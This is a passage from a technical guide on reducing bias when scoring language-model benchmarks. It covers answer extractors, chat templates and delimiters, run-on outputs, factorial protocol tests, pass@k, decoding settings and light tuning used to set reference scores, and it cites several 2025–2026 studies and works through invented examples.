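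Training changed more than the format of the answer. The share of responses that reasoned in Python code rose from 65% to over 90%, and the starting model was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. But asking for Python in the prompt raised the score by 15.0 points without training, so the model already had much of this ability. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still reported the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points, and they attributed the effect of random rewards to a bias in the training algorithm that amplifies habits from pretraining.

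According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), researchers still disagree about the cause. They have proposed the algorithm's bias, memorised test questions and the general strength of the starting model. All three are compatible with a starting score that was too low.

### Scores that are too high

Guessing raises scores whenever the method forces the model to choose. If a model knows a share $a$ of the answers and guesses evenly among $k$ options on the rest, its expected score is

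$$s = a + \frac{1-a}{k}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{ks-1}{k-1}.$$

A score of 44% on a four-option test corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers and guessing the rest at random. This estimate is rough, because a model that can rule out one or two options will guess better than chance.

Guessing can also hide elicitation bias. Suppose that, with a good prompt, a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a reference score of 70%. With a bad prompt, it guesses on every question and still scores 25%. The measured bias is −45 points, even though the bad prompt hid all 60 points of knowledge. Generative scoring doesn't have this floor because a response without an answer scores zero, so lucky guesses can account for part of the gap between likelihood and generative scores.

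The options alone may reveal which one is correct. Question writers often make the correct option longer or more precise than the others, and a model can learn to prefer such options without knowing the subject. To check for this, the evaluator can remove the question and score the model on the options alone. On 500 four-option questions, guessing gives 25% with a standard error of about 2 points, so a score of 38% would be strong evidence of a shortcut. The evaluator can then report a separate score for questions where the shortcut fails. This is more useful than subtracting the excess 13 points from the full score, which isn't justified because the model may know many of the answers it could also get through the shortcut.

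An extractor can also credit an answer that the model never gave. When Open-Reasoner-Zero's extractor finds no box in a response, it returns the entire text. Lyu's scoring program then compared the first character of that text with the answer key, so a response that began with the word "Answer" counted as option A. The base models received credit this way on 7.0% of their outputs and the trained models on 4.6%, though some of those responses may have started with the letter the model chose. Open-Reasoner-Zero's own code avoids the problem by applying the extractor only to a box inside answer tags.

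A high extraction rate can also be a sign that the extractor is counting stray letters as answers. The fixed extractor found a stated answer in only 6.7% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's outputs, almost all of which ran to the length limit. Qwen2.5-Math's extractor took a letter from 63.4% of the same outputs. If the extra letters were stray and matched the answer key a quarter of the time, they would add about 14 percentage points to the score.

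### Auditing the extractor

An evaluator can use saved outputs to check for extraction errors in both directions. The first step is to run a strict extractor, which accepts only clearly stated answers, and a looser one, which also accepts letters elsewhere in the text. If the two scores are close, the choice of extractor probably matters little, although both could miss the same answers. If the scores are far apart, someone has to read the outputs.

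The reading should be blind, so that the reader isn't tempted to find the right answer in an unclear response. Lyu's readers saw the question, the options and one response, but not the answer key, the model's name or what any extractor had found. They were told to report the last answer to the question shown, without solving it themselves, and to ignore any later questions the model had written. If the response didn't settle on exactly one option, they recorded no answer.

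Two language models each read 2,720 responses and agreed on 98.2% of them. A third model settled the rest. No person has checked these readings. Language models can make systematic errors when they extract answers, so it's sensible for a person to read at least part of the sample.

The outputs where the strict extractor finds no answer deserve the most attention. When Lyu's fixed extractor found an answer, the readers agreed with it 98.6% of the time. It found none in 179 of the 1,120 base-model responses, but the readers found an answer in about two-thirds of these. About 70 of those answers were correct. They make up 6.3% of all base-model responses and account for essentially the whole gap between the 53.7% and 60.0% scores.

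In an invented audit of 1,000 outputs, the strict extractor credits 420 answers and finds nothing in 150 outputs, and the looser one credits 510. A blind reader goes through all 150 and finds 60 correct answers. The reader also checks a random 200 of the other 850 and finds 2 that the strict extractor credited by mistake, which suggests about 8.5 such errors in all 850. The corrected score is

$$\frac{420 + 60 - 8.5}{1000} = 47.2\%.$$

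The strict extractor's 42.0% was about 5 points too low, and the looser one's 51.0% was about 4 points too high.

Outputs in which the extractor finds no answer should stay in the total, just as unfinished outputs should. The evaluator should also report how many of these outputs there are and how many of them contain no answer, since a better extractor can help only with the ones that do contain an answer.

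## Testing whether stripping delimiters or adding a template removes the bias

"Stripping the delimiters" can mean any of four operations, each on a different part of the protocol. None of them fixes every kind of error, and neither does adding a template. An evaluator has to find out which error is lowering the score, then check that the fix hasn't caused a new one.

| Operation | Error it can repair | Error it leaves |
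|---|---|---|
| Remove turn markers from the prompt | Bad answers caused by markers the model can't use | Run-on and misread answers |
| Remove the separator before the answer | Candidate answers that start with the wrong token, in likelihood scoring | Anything wrong with the rest of the prompt |
| Delete special tokens from the output | A marker that stops the extractor from matching a correct answer | Ordinary text after the answer |
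| Cut the output at the first delimiter | Run-on after a correct answer | Answers that the model never wrote, or wrote after the delimiter |

Removing turn markers changes the text that the model continues, so it can change the model's answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, scored 18 points higher on MATH500 without Qwen's template than with it. Sometimes the evaluator needs to remove only the marker that ends a message. If the evaluator starts the assistant's reply with "The answer is", a template that closes every message would mark those three words as a finished reply. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an option that removes the end tokens so that the model continues the reply.

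Deleting special tokens from the output is the weakest of the four. In the Baidu output that ran on from "Yes." into a forum page, deleting the web-document token only joins "Yes." to the web address, and the result still fails exact matching. Deleting the token also removes the clearest sign of where the answer ended, so any truncation has to happen first.

Trimming the output can't help when the answer itself is bad. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* describes a prompt with instructions to put the answer in a box, shown with the placeholder "ANSWER" inside. Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model, copied the placeholder in 43.8% of its outputs. Reading the first box instead of the last changed no model's score by more than 0.2 points. Adding one solved example, "What is 1+1?", almost eliminated the copying and raised Qwen3-8B's score from 22.1% to 33.7%.

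### One switch, several changes

Many evaluators run benchmarks with the open-source lm-evaluation-harness. *Chat Template Delimiter Handling Update* explains that, for likelihood scoring, the harness joins the question, a target delimiter and the answer. The delimiter is normally a single space, which suits base models because "Answer:" followed by " B" gives the usual tokens.

When the evaluator switches on the chat template, the harness replaces this delimiter with an empty string, regardless of the task's settings. The template is supposed to handle the spacing. In Qwen's template, for instance, the answer follows a line break, where a letter with no space before it is normal.

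The rule is sensible, but it makes one switch change both the text around the question and the first token of every candidate answer. By default, the switch also splits any solved examples into separate user and assistant turns, according to the harness's guide to chat templates, though a separate option turns this off. The cue "Answer:" ends up inside the user's turn, where the assistant marker separates it from the answer. The `gen_prefix` setting can put a cue such as "The answer is: " after that marker, next to the answer.

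Suppose a base model gets these invented scores:

| | Space before the answer | No space |
|---|---|---|
| No template | 62% | 41% |
| Template | 50% | 55% |

The template's effect depends on the delimiter. The markers lower the score by 12 points when the space is kept and raise it by 14 when it is removed, so neither figure alone describes the template's effect. The evaluator's 7-point drop after the switch can't be attributed to the template alone either, but it is the useful comparison for choosing a protocol, because it is the difference between the best scores in each row, 62% and 55%.

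The harness can also produce the other two scores, both with the switch off. For the top-right score, the evaluator sets the delimiter to an empty string. For the bottom-left score, the evaluator writes the markers into the question text and prints the tokens to check that each marker is still a single token.

Other tools also change several things at once. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies a template from one tokenizer to another, adds any missing tokens to the vocabulary, resizes the model's embeddings and sets the end token. On a base model, the new tokens would be untrained, and generation might no longer stop at the end-of-document token. If the score then changed, an evaluator couldn't tell whether the prompt or the stopping rule had caused it.

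### How much a cut would recover

Li and colleagues fixed Baidu's run-on problem by retraining the model with the end-of-document token included in the loss. An evaluator who has only the weights can't do that, but could truncate the outputs. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much truncation would help.

Run-on lowered the masked checkpoint's score by about 43 points on the 5,545 BBH questions with a fixed set of answers. In about 60% of the run-ons, the extra text began with the web-document token. Cutting the output at that token would recover $0.43 \times 0.60 \approx 0.26$, or 26 points, and leave a loss of about 17 points.

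| Checkpoint and treatment | Score on the 5,545 questions |
|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 50.3% |
| After it, token masked | 25.9% |
| The same outputs, cut at the web-document token (estimate) | 51.9% |
| After it, token restored | 69.1% |

The partial repair could be more misleading than the original fault, because a halved score makes people look for a bug. A developer who saw 50.3% before training and 51.9% after it would probably conclude that 200 billion tokens had done little for reasoning and wouldn't look any further, even though the restored checkpoint shows a gain of about 19 points.

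The 60% is approximate, and a true share of 55% or 65% would change the estimated recovery to 24 or 28 points. The cut must also leave an answer the scorer accepts. In the example above, a full stop separates "Yes" from the web-document token. If the software makes the cut after the filter has run, the scorer receives "Yes." and may reject it. Cutting the raw output first gives the filter a normal ending to work with. The estimate also assumes that the token never appears before the answer, because a cut there would remove the answer too.

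The figures also cover only part of BBH. This audit included almost none of its 500 questions with exact numerical answers, where restoring the token raised the score from 40.2% to 83.0%. Run-on probably lowered the score a lot there too, but the 60% figure may not apply.

The remaining 17 points are harder to recover because those run-ons don't share an opening token. An evaluator who tried to recover them by cutting each filtered answer after the first complete option, such as "(A)", would credit some wrong answers. For one question, the key was (A) and the model answered "(A) and (B)". The filter had already removed the unrelated text that followed, so "and (B)" was part of the answer. Cutting after the first option would leave "(A)", which matches the key, whereas cutting at the web-document token leaves the answer intact, and the scorer correctly rejects it.

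Double answers are probably rare on these questions, so the harsher cut would add little false credit. The risk is greater with other kinds of answer, since a cut at the first comma turns "1,200" into "1" and a cut at the first space turns "2 or 3" into "2". The evaluator can estimate the false credit by reading a sample of the answers that changed from wrong to right after the cut.

### Experiments that cross models with formats

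When a base model is tested in plain text and a tuned model in its template, the two differ in both weights and format. Testing both models in both formats separates the two effects. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) did this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* with 120 pairs, each a base model and an "aligned" version that had gone through post-training.

The models had to predict 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games such as bargaining and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The researchers took the probabilities the models gave to possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject", and correlated them with what people chose. This measures how well a model predicts people, not its capability in the usual sense, because people often choose badly and a model that always chose well would predict them poorly.

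| Formats compared | Base wins per aligned win | Share won by base models |
|---|---|---|
| Base in plain text, aligned in its template | 9.7 | 91% |
| Both in plain text | 5.0 | 83% |
| Both in the aligned model's template | 5.3 | 84% |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that the base models' advantage comes from their weights, not the prompt format. In support of this, the base models won about five times as often as the aligned models when both used the same format, whichever format that was. The size of the lead may depend partly on format, because the ratio was roughly twice as high when the formats differed. The advantage is also specific to repeated games. In one-shot games, the aligned models predicted people better in 57 of 71 pairs.

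Shapira and colleagues excluded a pair of models from a game if either model gave the possible decisions less than 80% of the probability on average. If a template made a base model produce nonsense, the pair would have been excluded rather than counted as a loss, so the results don't show that base models can generally handle a template.

The prompts also ended with a strong answer cue, the unfinished data record `{"decision": "`. Almost any document containing this text goes on to name a decision. When the researchers replaced the record with an unstructured ending, the probability that these base models assigned to the possible decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. The record may therefore have kept the models on task inside an unfamiliar template.

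The template comparison in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, from September 2026, can't fill this gap because all six of its models are instruction-tuned, even those whose names don't say so. The table shows how many of 200 mathematics questions each model got right with a limit of 50 output tokens, starting with the largest loss:

| Instruction-tuned model | Correct without template | Correct with template | Change in percentage points |
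|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 2 | −39.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 41 | 5 | −18.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 45 | 14 | −15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88 | 73 | −7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44 | 40 | −2.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68 | 67 | −0.5 |

Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B had net losses of one and four questions, which could easily be chance. Qwen3-32B's loss of 39 points is far too large to be chance, but the model doesn't do badly with every template. In a larger test on 10,000 questions, its best score, 51.4%, came from a templated prompt that put the solved example in its own pair of turns. The plain-text prompt from the table scored 34.8% on the same questions. The two prompts also differ in their wording and extractors, so the layout of the example may not explain the gap.

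The length limit may explain much of the 39-point loss. Even without a template, Qwen3-32B often started to reason and ran out of tokens before it gave an answer. On the hardest fifth of the questions, 75.2% of its outputs had no boxed answer with a 50-token limit, and it scored 5.6%. With 1,024 tokens, the share without a boxed answer fell to 34.6% and the score rose to 37.0%. If the template encouraged longer reasoning, the short limit would have caused a large loss. Repeating the comparison with 1,024 tokens would show whether this happened.

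### A factorial test

An evaluator can avoid these ambiguities by trying every combination of a few choices on the same items. Statisticians call this a factorial test. A practical version has three prompt formats, two stopping rules and two extractors:

- **Prompt format:** the bare question, a few-shot prompt, or the same few-shot text inside one user turn of a chat template.
- **Stopping rule:** an end token or the length limit only, or the same output cut at a delimiter chosen beforehand, such as "Question:".
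- **Extractor:** a strict one or a looser one, as in an extractor audit.

The first two formats differ only in the solved examples, and the last two only in the template. Every run should stop at the same end tokens, including the end-of-document token and the template's closing marker, and have a generous length limit.

This gives 12 scores but needs only three outputs per item, one for each format, or 3,000 outputs for 1,000 items. The evaluator saves the full outputs, then applies the cut and the extractors. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the delimiters on separate items.

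Here is an invented set of results for a base model on 1,000 items:

| Prompt format | Uncut, strict | Uncut, looser | Cut, strict | Cut, looser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 20% | 29% | 23% | 33% |
| Few-shot | 24% | 27% | 57% | 59% |
| Few-shot in a template | 44% | 46% | 45% | 47% |

Without the cut, the template raises the few-shot score from 24% to 44% with the strict extractor, but with the cut, it lowers the score from 57% to 45%. In this example, the model usually ends its turn when it answers inside the template, so it rarely runs on, but it answers fewer questions correctly.

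The difference between those two effects is the interaction between template and cut:

$$(45 - 57) - (44 - 24) = -32 \text{ points}.$$

The interaction measures how much the template's effect differs between the two stopping rules. It is large here, so the evaluator has to name the stopping rule when describing the template's effect.

### Intervals and sample size

Because every format uses the same items, the evaluator can compare results item by item. Let $b$ be the share of items that only the first protocol scores as correct, and $c$ the share that only the second does. The difference in scores is $d = b - c$, and with $n$ items its standard error is

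$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose that, with the cut and the strict extractor, 6% of the 1,000 items are correct only with the template and 18% only without it. The template's effect on accuracy is then −12 points, with a standard error of 1.5 points and a 95% interval from about −15 to −9. For an interaction, the standard error is the standard deviation of the per-item difference of differences, divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

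The number of items needed depends on the smallest difference that matters, $\delta$, and the share of items whose result changes, $q = b + c$. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q - \delta^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If 20% of the items change and the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 5 points, this gives

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{0.20 - 0.0025}{0.0025} \approx 620.$$

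Testing the two formats on different items would take about 1,570 items per format, at an accuracy near 50%. Detecting an interaction of 5 points takes about 1,240 items if its two differences vary independently. With only 200 items, the smallest difference the test would reliably detect is about 9 points.

Twelve scores allow 66 pairwise comparisons, so a few will probably look significant by chance. It is better to name the important comparisons in advance. If there are five of these and the evaluator tests each at the 1% level, detecting a 5-point difference requires about 920 items.

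### Gone or only moved

The test only compares protocols with each other, so the evaluator needs a reference score to measure the bias. Suppose it is 62% for the invented model. Using the strict extractor, the few-shot prompt has a bias of −38 points without the cut and −5 with it. The template without the cut has a bias of −18. Adding the template to the uncut few-shot prompt therefore reduces the bias by 20 points. Most of the original loss came from run-on, but most of the remaining loss comes from worse answers, which no stopping rule or extractor can recover. An evaluator who saw only the 20-point reduction might wrongly conclude that the problem was solved.

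The identity for measured accuracy helps to separate these cases. A real repair brings the expected score closer to the reference by crediting more correct answers or getting the model to give more of them. A repair that credits more correct answers but makes the model give fewer of them has partly moved the bias from the scoring to the model's answers. A score can also rise because the scorer credits more wrong answers, such as "(A) and (B)". If a cut adds 30 credited answers and a blind reader finds that 12 of them are wrong, the cut has recovered only 18 correct answers.

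Equal averages can also hide a bias that has moved between items. If adding a template corrects the model's answers on 10% of the items and makes its answers wrong on another 10%, the average stays the same. The gains might all be in history and the losses all in chemistry, which would matter a lot to someone testing for dangerous chemical knowledge. The evaluator can detect such a shift by counting $b$ and $c$ separately for each subject.

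Before concluding that the bias is gone, the evaluator should set a margin, for example 3 points, and check that the whole interval for the difference from the reference score lies inside it. A statistically insignificant difference is not enough. If 20% of 620 items change score, the interval extends about 3.5 points either way, so even a measured difference of zero couldn't rule out a bias of 3 points. The score should also stay inside the margin when the evaluator changes the stopping rule or the extractor, and a blind reading should find few errors in either direction.

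Close agreement among all 12 scores does not rule out bias, because every prompt could share a fault, such as a missing start token, that makes all the scores too low. The reference score therefore has to come from a wider search than the 12 protocols in the test.

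## Setting a reference score: repeated sampling and light tuning

To find ability that no prompt brought out, an evaluator can sample many answers to each question, or briefly train the model on the form of the task and test it again. Both methods usually give higher scores than a single answer to a hand-written prompt. They can also overstate the model's ability, because sampling more answers makes a lucky guess more likely, and training can teach the model something it didn't know.

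### Counting questions solved at least once

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ independent answers to a question is correct, averaged over all the questions. If each answer to a question is correct with probability $p$, pass@k for that question is $1-(1-p)^k$. The evaluator doesn't know $p$, so the usual method is to draw $n \ge k$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and compute

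$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct one.

Suppose a model answers three questions ten times each, and gets 0, 3 and 10 answers right. Pass@1 is the average of 0, 0.3 and 1, or 43%. For pass@5, the second question scores $1 - 21/252 = 0.917$ and the others stay at 0 and 1, so the average is 64%. Putting 0.3 into $1-(1-p)^5$ would give 0.832 for the second question, and this shortcut underestimates pass@5 on average.

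The first question scores zero, but ten failures are weak evidence that the model can't solve it. After $n$ failures in a row, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. In the Baidu case, even 128 failed attempts at each AIME2026 problem are still consistent with a success rate of up to 2.3% on any one problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) points out that a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

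Pass@k belongs in the reference score only if the user can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with good tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 is achievable in practice. Someone who asks 100 times for a historical date and gets 12 different replies has no similar way to pick out the correct one, so the reference should be the best score with a single answer or a majority vote.

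### What many attempts revealed about base models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 base models on six benchmarks. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

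Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made correct answers more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. They treat the base model's pass@256 as a rough upper limit on what such training can achieve.

They also left solved examples out of the prompts so that both models got the same bare instruction. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical answers, but some of the many samples were well formatted and correct. Repeated sampling can therefore make up for a poor prompt, but it takes more attempts. If only one answer in ten is readable, the evaluator needs about ten times as many attempts to see the same number of successes.

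The coding tests aren't evidence about base models, because their starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's reasoning.

Yang re-examined whether base models overtake trained models, using a stricter statistical test that requires clear evidence that the trained model leads at a small number of attempts and trails at a larger one. Of nine public checkpoints, including four that Yue and colleagues had relied on, only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing nine at once. The effect was clear in new training runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a true base model. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead throughout.

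In that last result, thousands of samples from the base weights still gave a lower score than modest training did, so a reference score based on repeated sampling alone misses some of what the model can do after tuning. The comparison doesn't show whether the example solutions taught the model something new.

### Pass@k depends on the decoding settings

A higher temperature spreads probability over more tokens, which makes the answers more varied but each one less reliable. Two common settings limit this by excluding unlikely tokens. Top-p keeps only the most probable tokens, just enough that their combined probability reaches $p$, and min-p drops tokens that are much less likely than the most probable one.

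*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) includes a sweep of 20 combinations for one checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning, on 150 problems. These four show the pattern:

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0 | 28.4% | 37.7% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 26.7% | 43.2% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.9% | 29.5% |
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 23.8% | 46.7% |

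The setting with the best pass@1 scores 9 points below the best setting at pass@64. At temperature 2, min-p alone makes a difference of 17 points. Small changes to ordinary settings matter less. For example, in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen3-4B model trained with reinforcement learning had a pass@256 of 58.3%, 61.4% and 59.1% at temperatures of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

Neither sweep used a base model. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers less varied, so a model trained this way may gain more from a high temperature than a base model would. The evaluator has to find the best temperature for each checkpoint, using items separate from those used for the score.

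The limit on answer length also affects the comparison. Yang compared DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model, which had already learned to write long reasoning. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model reached the limit in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, and never overtook DeepScaleR. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the starting model did overtake DeepScaleR on the same 1,000 problems.

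Even with fixed settings, the result varies with the task and the model's size. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that Qwen2.5-7B overtook its trained version at 64 attempts on AIME problems, while the 32-billion-parameter model never overtook its own. On logic-grid puzzles, both trained versions solved problems that their base models didn't. The researchers advise treating pass@k as informative but incomplete.

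### Few possible answers make guessing pay

*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where pass@k stops measuring ability. The correct answers to a set of probability problems took only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the comparison model, which had not received the additional training being studied, got every problem right at least once. The paper calls it the base model, but it is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has had instruction tuning.

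Guessing evenly among 30 values gives a pass@k of

$$1 - \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^k,$$

which is 3% for one attempt, 49% for 20 and 89% for 64. With four options, ten guesses are enough for 94%, so pass@k is almost useless for multiple-choice tests. Competition problems are safer but not immune. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and even blind guessing would solve 12% of the problems in 128 attempts and 64% in 1,024.

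Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions. They found at least one correct chain of reasoning for 24 out of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge. Guessing therefore explains few of those successes, though the AIME sample is tiny.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a different measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems that the model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training data, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 14.9% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four-fifths of the time. A threshold of 20% is well above the 3% that guessing among 30 values would give, so lucky guesses add little to the score. Dragoi and colleagues show that pass@k is a weighted average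 of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and at $k = 256$ the average threshold is only 0.4%.

An evaluator can also measure luck directly by scoring each question's samples against the answer to a different question. The resulting pass@k shows how often the model would hit an answer by chance, including the effect of values it guesses often. If the real pass@64 is 70% and the mismatched one is 65%, the real score is weak evidence of ability.

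### Base models against their tuned versions

An evaluator could instead use the instruction-tuned version's score as the reference, but this assumes that tuning always brings out more capability. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested this assumption on 16 open models of up to a trillion parameters, with 20 attempts per question.

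On GSM8K without solved examples, the base models scored higher than their tuned versions. The base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems, 32.7 points more than the tuned version. With eight solved examples, the gap shrank to about 4 points, 95.4% against 91.5%. The tuned model evidently had the ability but the prompt without examples failed to bring it out, so tuned models can have elicitation bias too.

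Tuning improved smaller models' scores on MATH500, raising Llama3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2%. The gap between base and tuned versions also depended on the grading program. Qwen3-14B's base version led its tuned version by 10.8 points under one grader and by 0.8 under another.

Munjal and colleagues used matching prompts for the base and tuned models but sampled their answers differently. They forced each base model to start its answers with different first tokens, then always took the most probable continuation. They sampled the tuned models' 20 answers at random, so those answers could easily repeat. This favours the base models in a count of questions solved at least once. The results for MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, may also contain a copying error. Two unrelated base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical scores in six of its seven categories, and both beat the base version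 of Llama3-70B overall.

Yue and colleagues used the same prompt and sampling settings for the base models and their trained versions, and the trained versions scored higher with one attempt. But the prompt was usually the one used in the trained version's training, so the base model had less practice with it, and identical prompts don't guarantee a fair comparison. It is safer to give each model the prompt that works best for it and to count the tuned version's score as one candidate for the reference score.

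### Learned prompt vectors

Light tuning starts from the base weights and tries to teach the model only the form of the test. The lightest version leaves the weights unchanged and trains a soft prompt, which is a set of extra embedding vectors that don't correspond to words. The evaluator puts these vectors in front of the prompt's own embeddings, and training adjusts them until the model gives the expected answers to practice questions. The model receives $[S; E(X)]$, where $S$ is the soft prompt and $E(X)$ is the prompt's embeddings.

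*Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the German developer Aleph Alpha, tests this on seven models and seven datasets. The researchers trained 10 vectors for 80 steps, using about 640 examples from each benchmark's training set. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the vectors contain about 42,000 numbers, or 0.0006% of the model's size, and training takes about a minute and a half.

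They measured knowledge and format separately. For multiple-choice questions, they tested knowledge by checking whether the model gave the right option the highest likelihood. For open questions, a language model checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the output. In a blog post about the paper, Erkan reports that correct formatting rose to between 90% and 100% while knowledge stayed flat. Multiple-choice formats took about 40 steps to learn, and open-ended formats took about 80.

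The vectors mainly raised one term in the identity for measured accuracy, the chance that the scorer credits a correct answer. An evaluator who already reads outputs carefully should expect a much smaller gain. The flat knowledge score is also less conclusive for open questions. It credits a base model with the correct answer, 16, even if the model then repeats the question and answers 8. If tuning makes the model keep 16 as its answer, its answers have improved but the score doesn't change.

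Soft prompts also made the base models' ranking more like that of their post-trained versions. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because strict matching gave many base models scores near zero with ordinary prompts. The software broke ties alphabetically, so the rankings with ordinary prompts were largely noise. A good answer extractor might have improved those rankings without any training.

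### Giving every model the same practice

Tuning the weights can change scores much more. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) examines why recent base models scored so well, using 56 models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. Around that time, some developers had begun to add instructions and question-answer data to pretraining.

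The researchers then trained every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. Both gaps fell to half a point, which is within the noise. They also gave the practice data only to older models, which then scored 9 and 22 points higher than the untreated ones. Training both groups on the same data closed these gaps again.

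Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 beat Llama 2 and Pythia at every level of training compute, and all the Pythia models scored at chance on MMLU. After it, the three families followed almost the same trend. An evaluator using only the standard prompt would have found no general knowledge in the Pythia models, even though they had about as much as models from the other two families trained with equal compute.

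Some apparently sudden abilities moved as well. In untuned models, MMLU scores stay at chance until pretraining reaches a certain amount of computation, then rise. Researchers call this emergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tracked that point in the older models during tuning:

| Practice examples | Pretraining operations at which scores leave chance | Fit of a smooth trend ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
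| 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.63 |
| 6,400 | $5.6 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.80 |
| 16,000 | $1.1 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.91 |
| 64,000 | $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.95 |

After tuning on 64,000 examples, the ability appeared in models with about a twentieth of the computation, roughly the difference between Pythia's 6.9-billion and 410-million-parameter versions. As with the OLMo checkpoints, much of the apparent jump in knowledge came from the models learning to handle lettered options.

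Shared training doesn't always put models on an equal footing, though. In *Singularity-Bench*, Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents continue the pretraining of Llama-3.2-1B, a base model. Each checkpoint then went through the same five hours of reinforcement learning on 43,000 mathematics, coding and science prompts before a final test. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning mostly taught answer format. After it, the original base model scored 9.5% and the best agent's checkpoint scored 31.9%.

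Three checkpoints did significantly worse than the original base model, despite the shared stage. They either imitated long reasoning without finishing within the 16,000-token limit or never wrote code in the form the test required. Five hours of training on the format did not remove these faults, so a reference score from a tuned model needs the same checks on stopping and extraction as any other score.

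### Whether tuning reveals or teaches

The main objection to tuned reference scores is that the training may have created the ability being measured. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes already reachable behaviour more likely from training that expands the set of behaviours the model can reach. The type of training isn't enough to tell which has happened. Training on example solutions of high enough quality can teach new behaviour, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour.

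In the experiments above, a few hundred examples and 42,000 adjustable numbers could teach a model a short rule or a recurring fact, but little broad knowledge. Three passes through 600,000 mathematics examples could teach it a great deal of mathematics, so the tuned GSM8K scores may partly reflect what the models learned during tuning. The models' equal scores after tuning don't rule this out, because models of similar quality might learn equally well from the same examples.

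The evidence that tuning reveals knowledge models already have is stronger for MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues dropped the lettered options and compared full answer texts, the gap between newer and older models fell from 7 points to 1 without any tuning. The older models therefore already knew about as much as the newer ones.

Learning curves give a weaker clue. A score that jumps after a few hundred examples and then levels off suggests the model learned the format, while a steady climb suggests it is learning the subject. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) warns against relying on this, since learning either one can raise accuracy as the data grow. A model could also learn a simple new rule in few steps.

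Training on other subjects is a better control. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, as lettered multiple choice, and this produced an 11-point gap between newer and older models. Tuning the models on the MMLU practice questions reduced the gap to 1 point, so the practice data needed to match the test's format more than its content.

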